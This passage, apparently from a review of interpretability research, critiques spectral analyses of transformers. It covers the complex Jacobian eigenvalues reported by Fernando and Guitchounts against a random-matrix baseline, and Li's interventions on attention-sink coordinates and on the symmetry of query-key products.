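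Fernando and Guitchounts report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of their Jacobians are complex, and take this as a sign that trained transformers move information by rotating it. They do not compare this figure with a random baseline. A random real 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex. The 98% figure alone is therefore not evidence of a learned property.

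### What interventions add

Observing that a spectral measure correlates with some behavior doesn't show that changing the measure would change the behavior. Li's work includes two experiments that help determine whether it would.

In the study of attention matrices, Li fixed three coordinates of the residual stream at every layer. These coordinates normally have enormous values and seem to help create attention sinks. In Llama, attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, the average Kreiss constant after subtracting P rose from 1.41 to 7.44, and prediction error rose sharply. This does not establish that losing the damping harmed the model, because the same intervention also did great harm to GPT-2 and Pythia, where the sinks survived. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 while the constant rose only from 1.94 to 2.40. In Pythia, the loss rose from 3.4 to 9.2 although the constant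 fell, so a model can be seriously damaged without becoming more prone to transient growth by this measure.

The other experiment tested whether non-normality is necessary. Li trained small two-layer transformers with a penalty that pushed the product W_qᵀW_k of each head towards a symmetric matrix, which is normal. The networks still learned to continue repeated sequences, but those that learned a separate vector for each position took 2.9 times as long as they did without the penalty.
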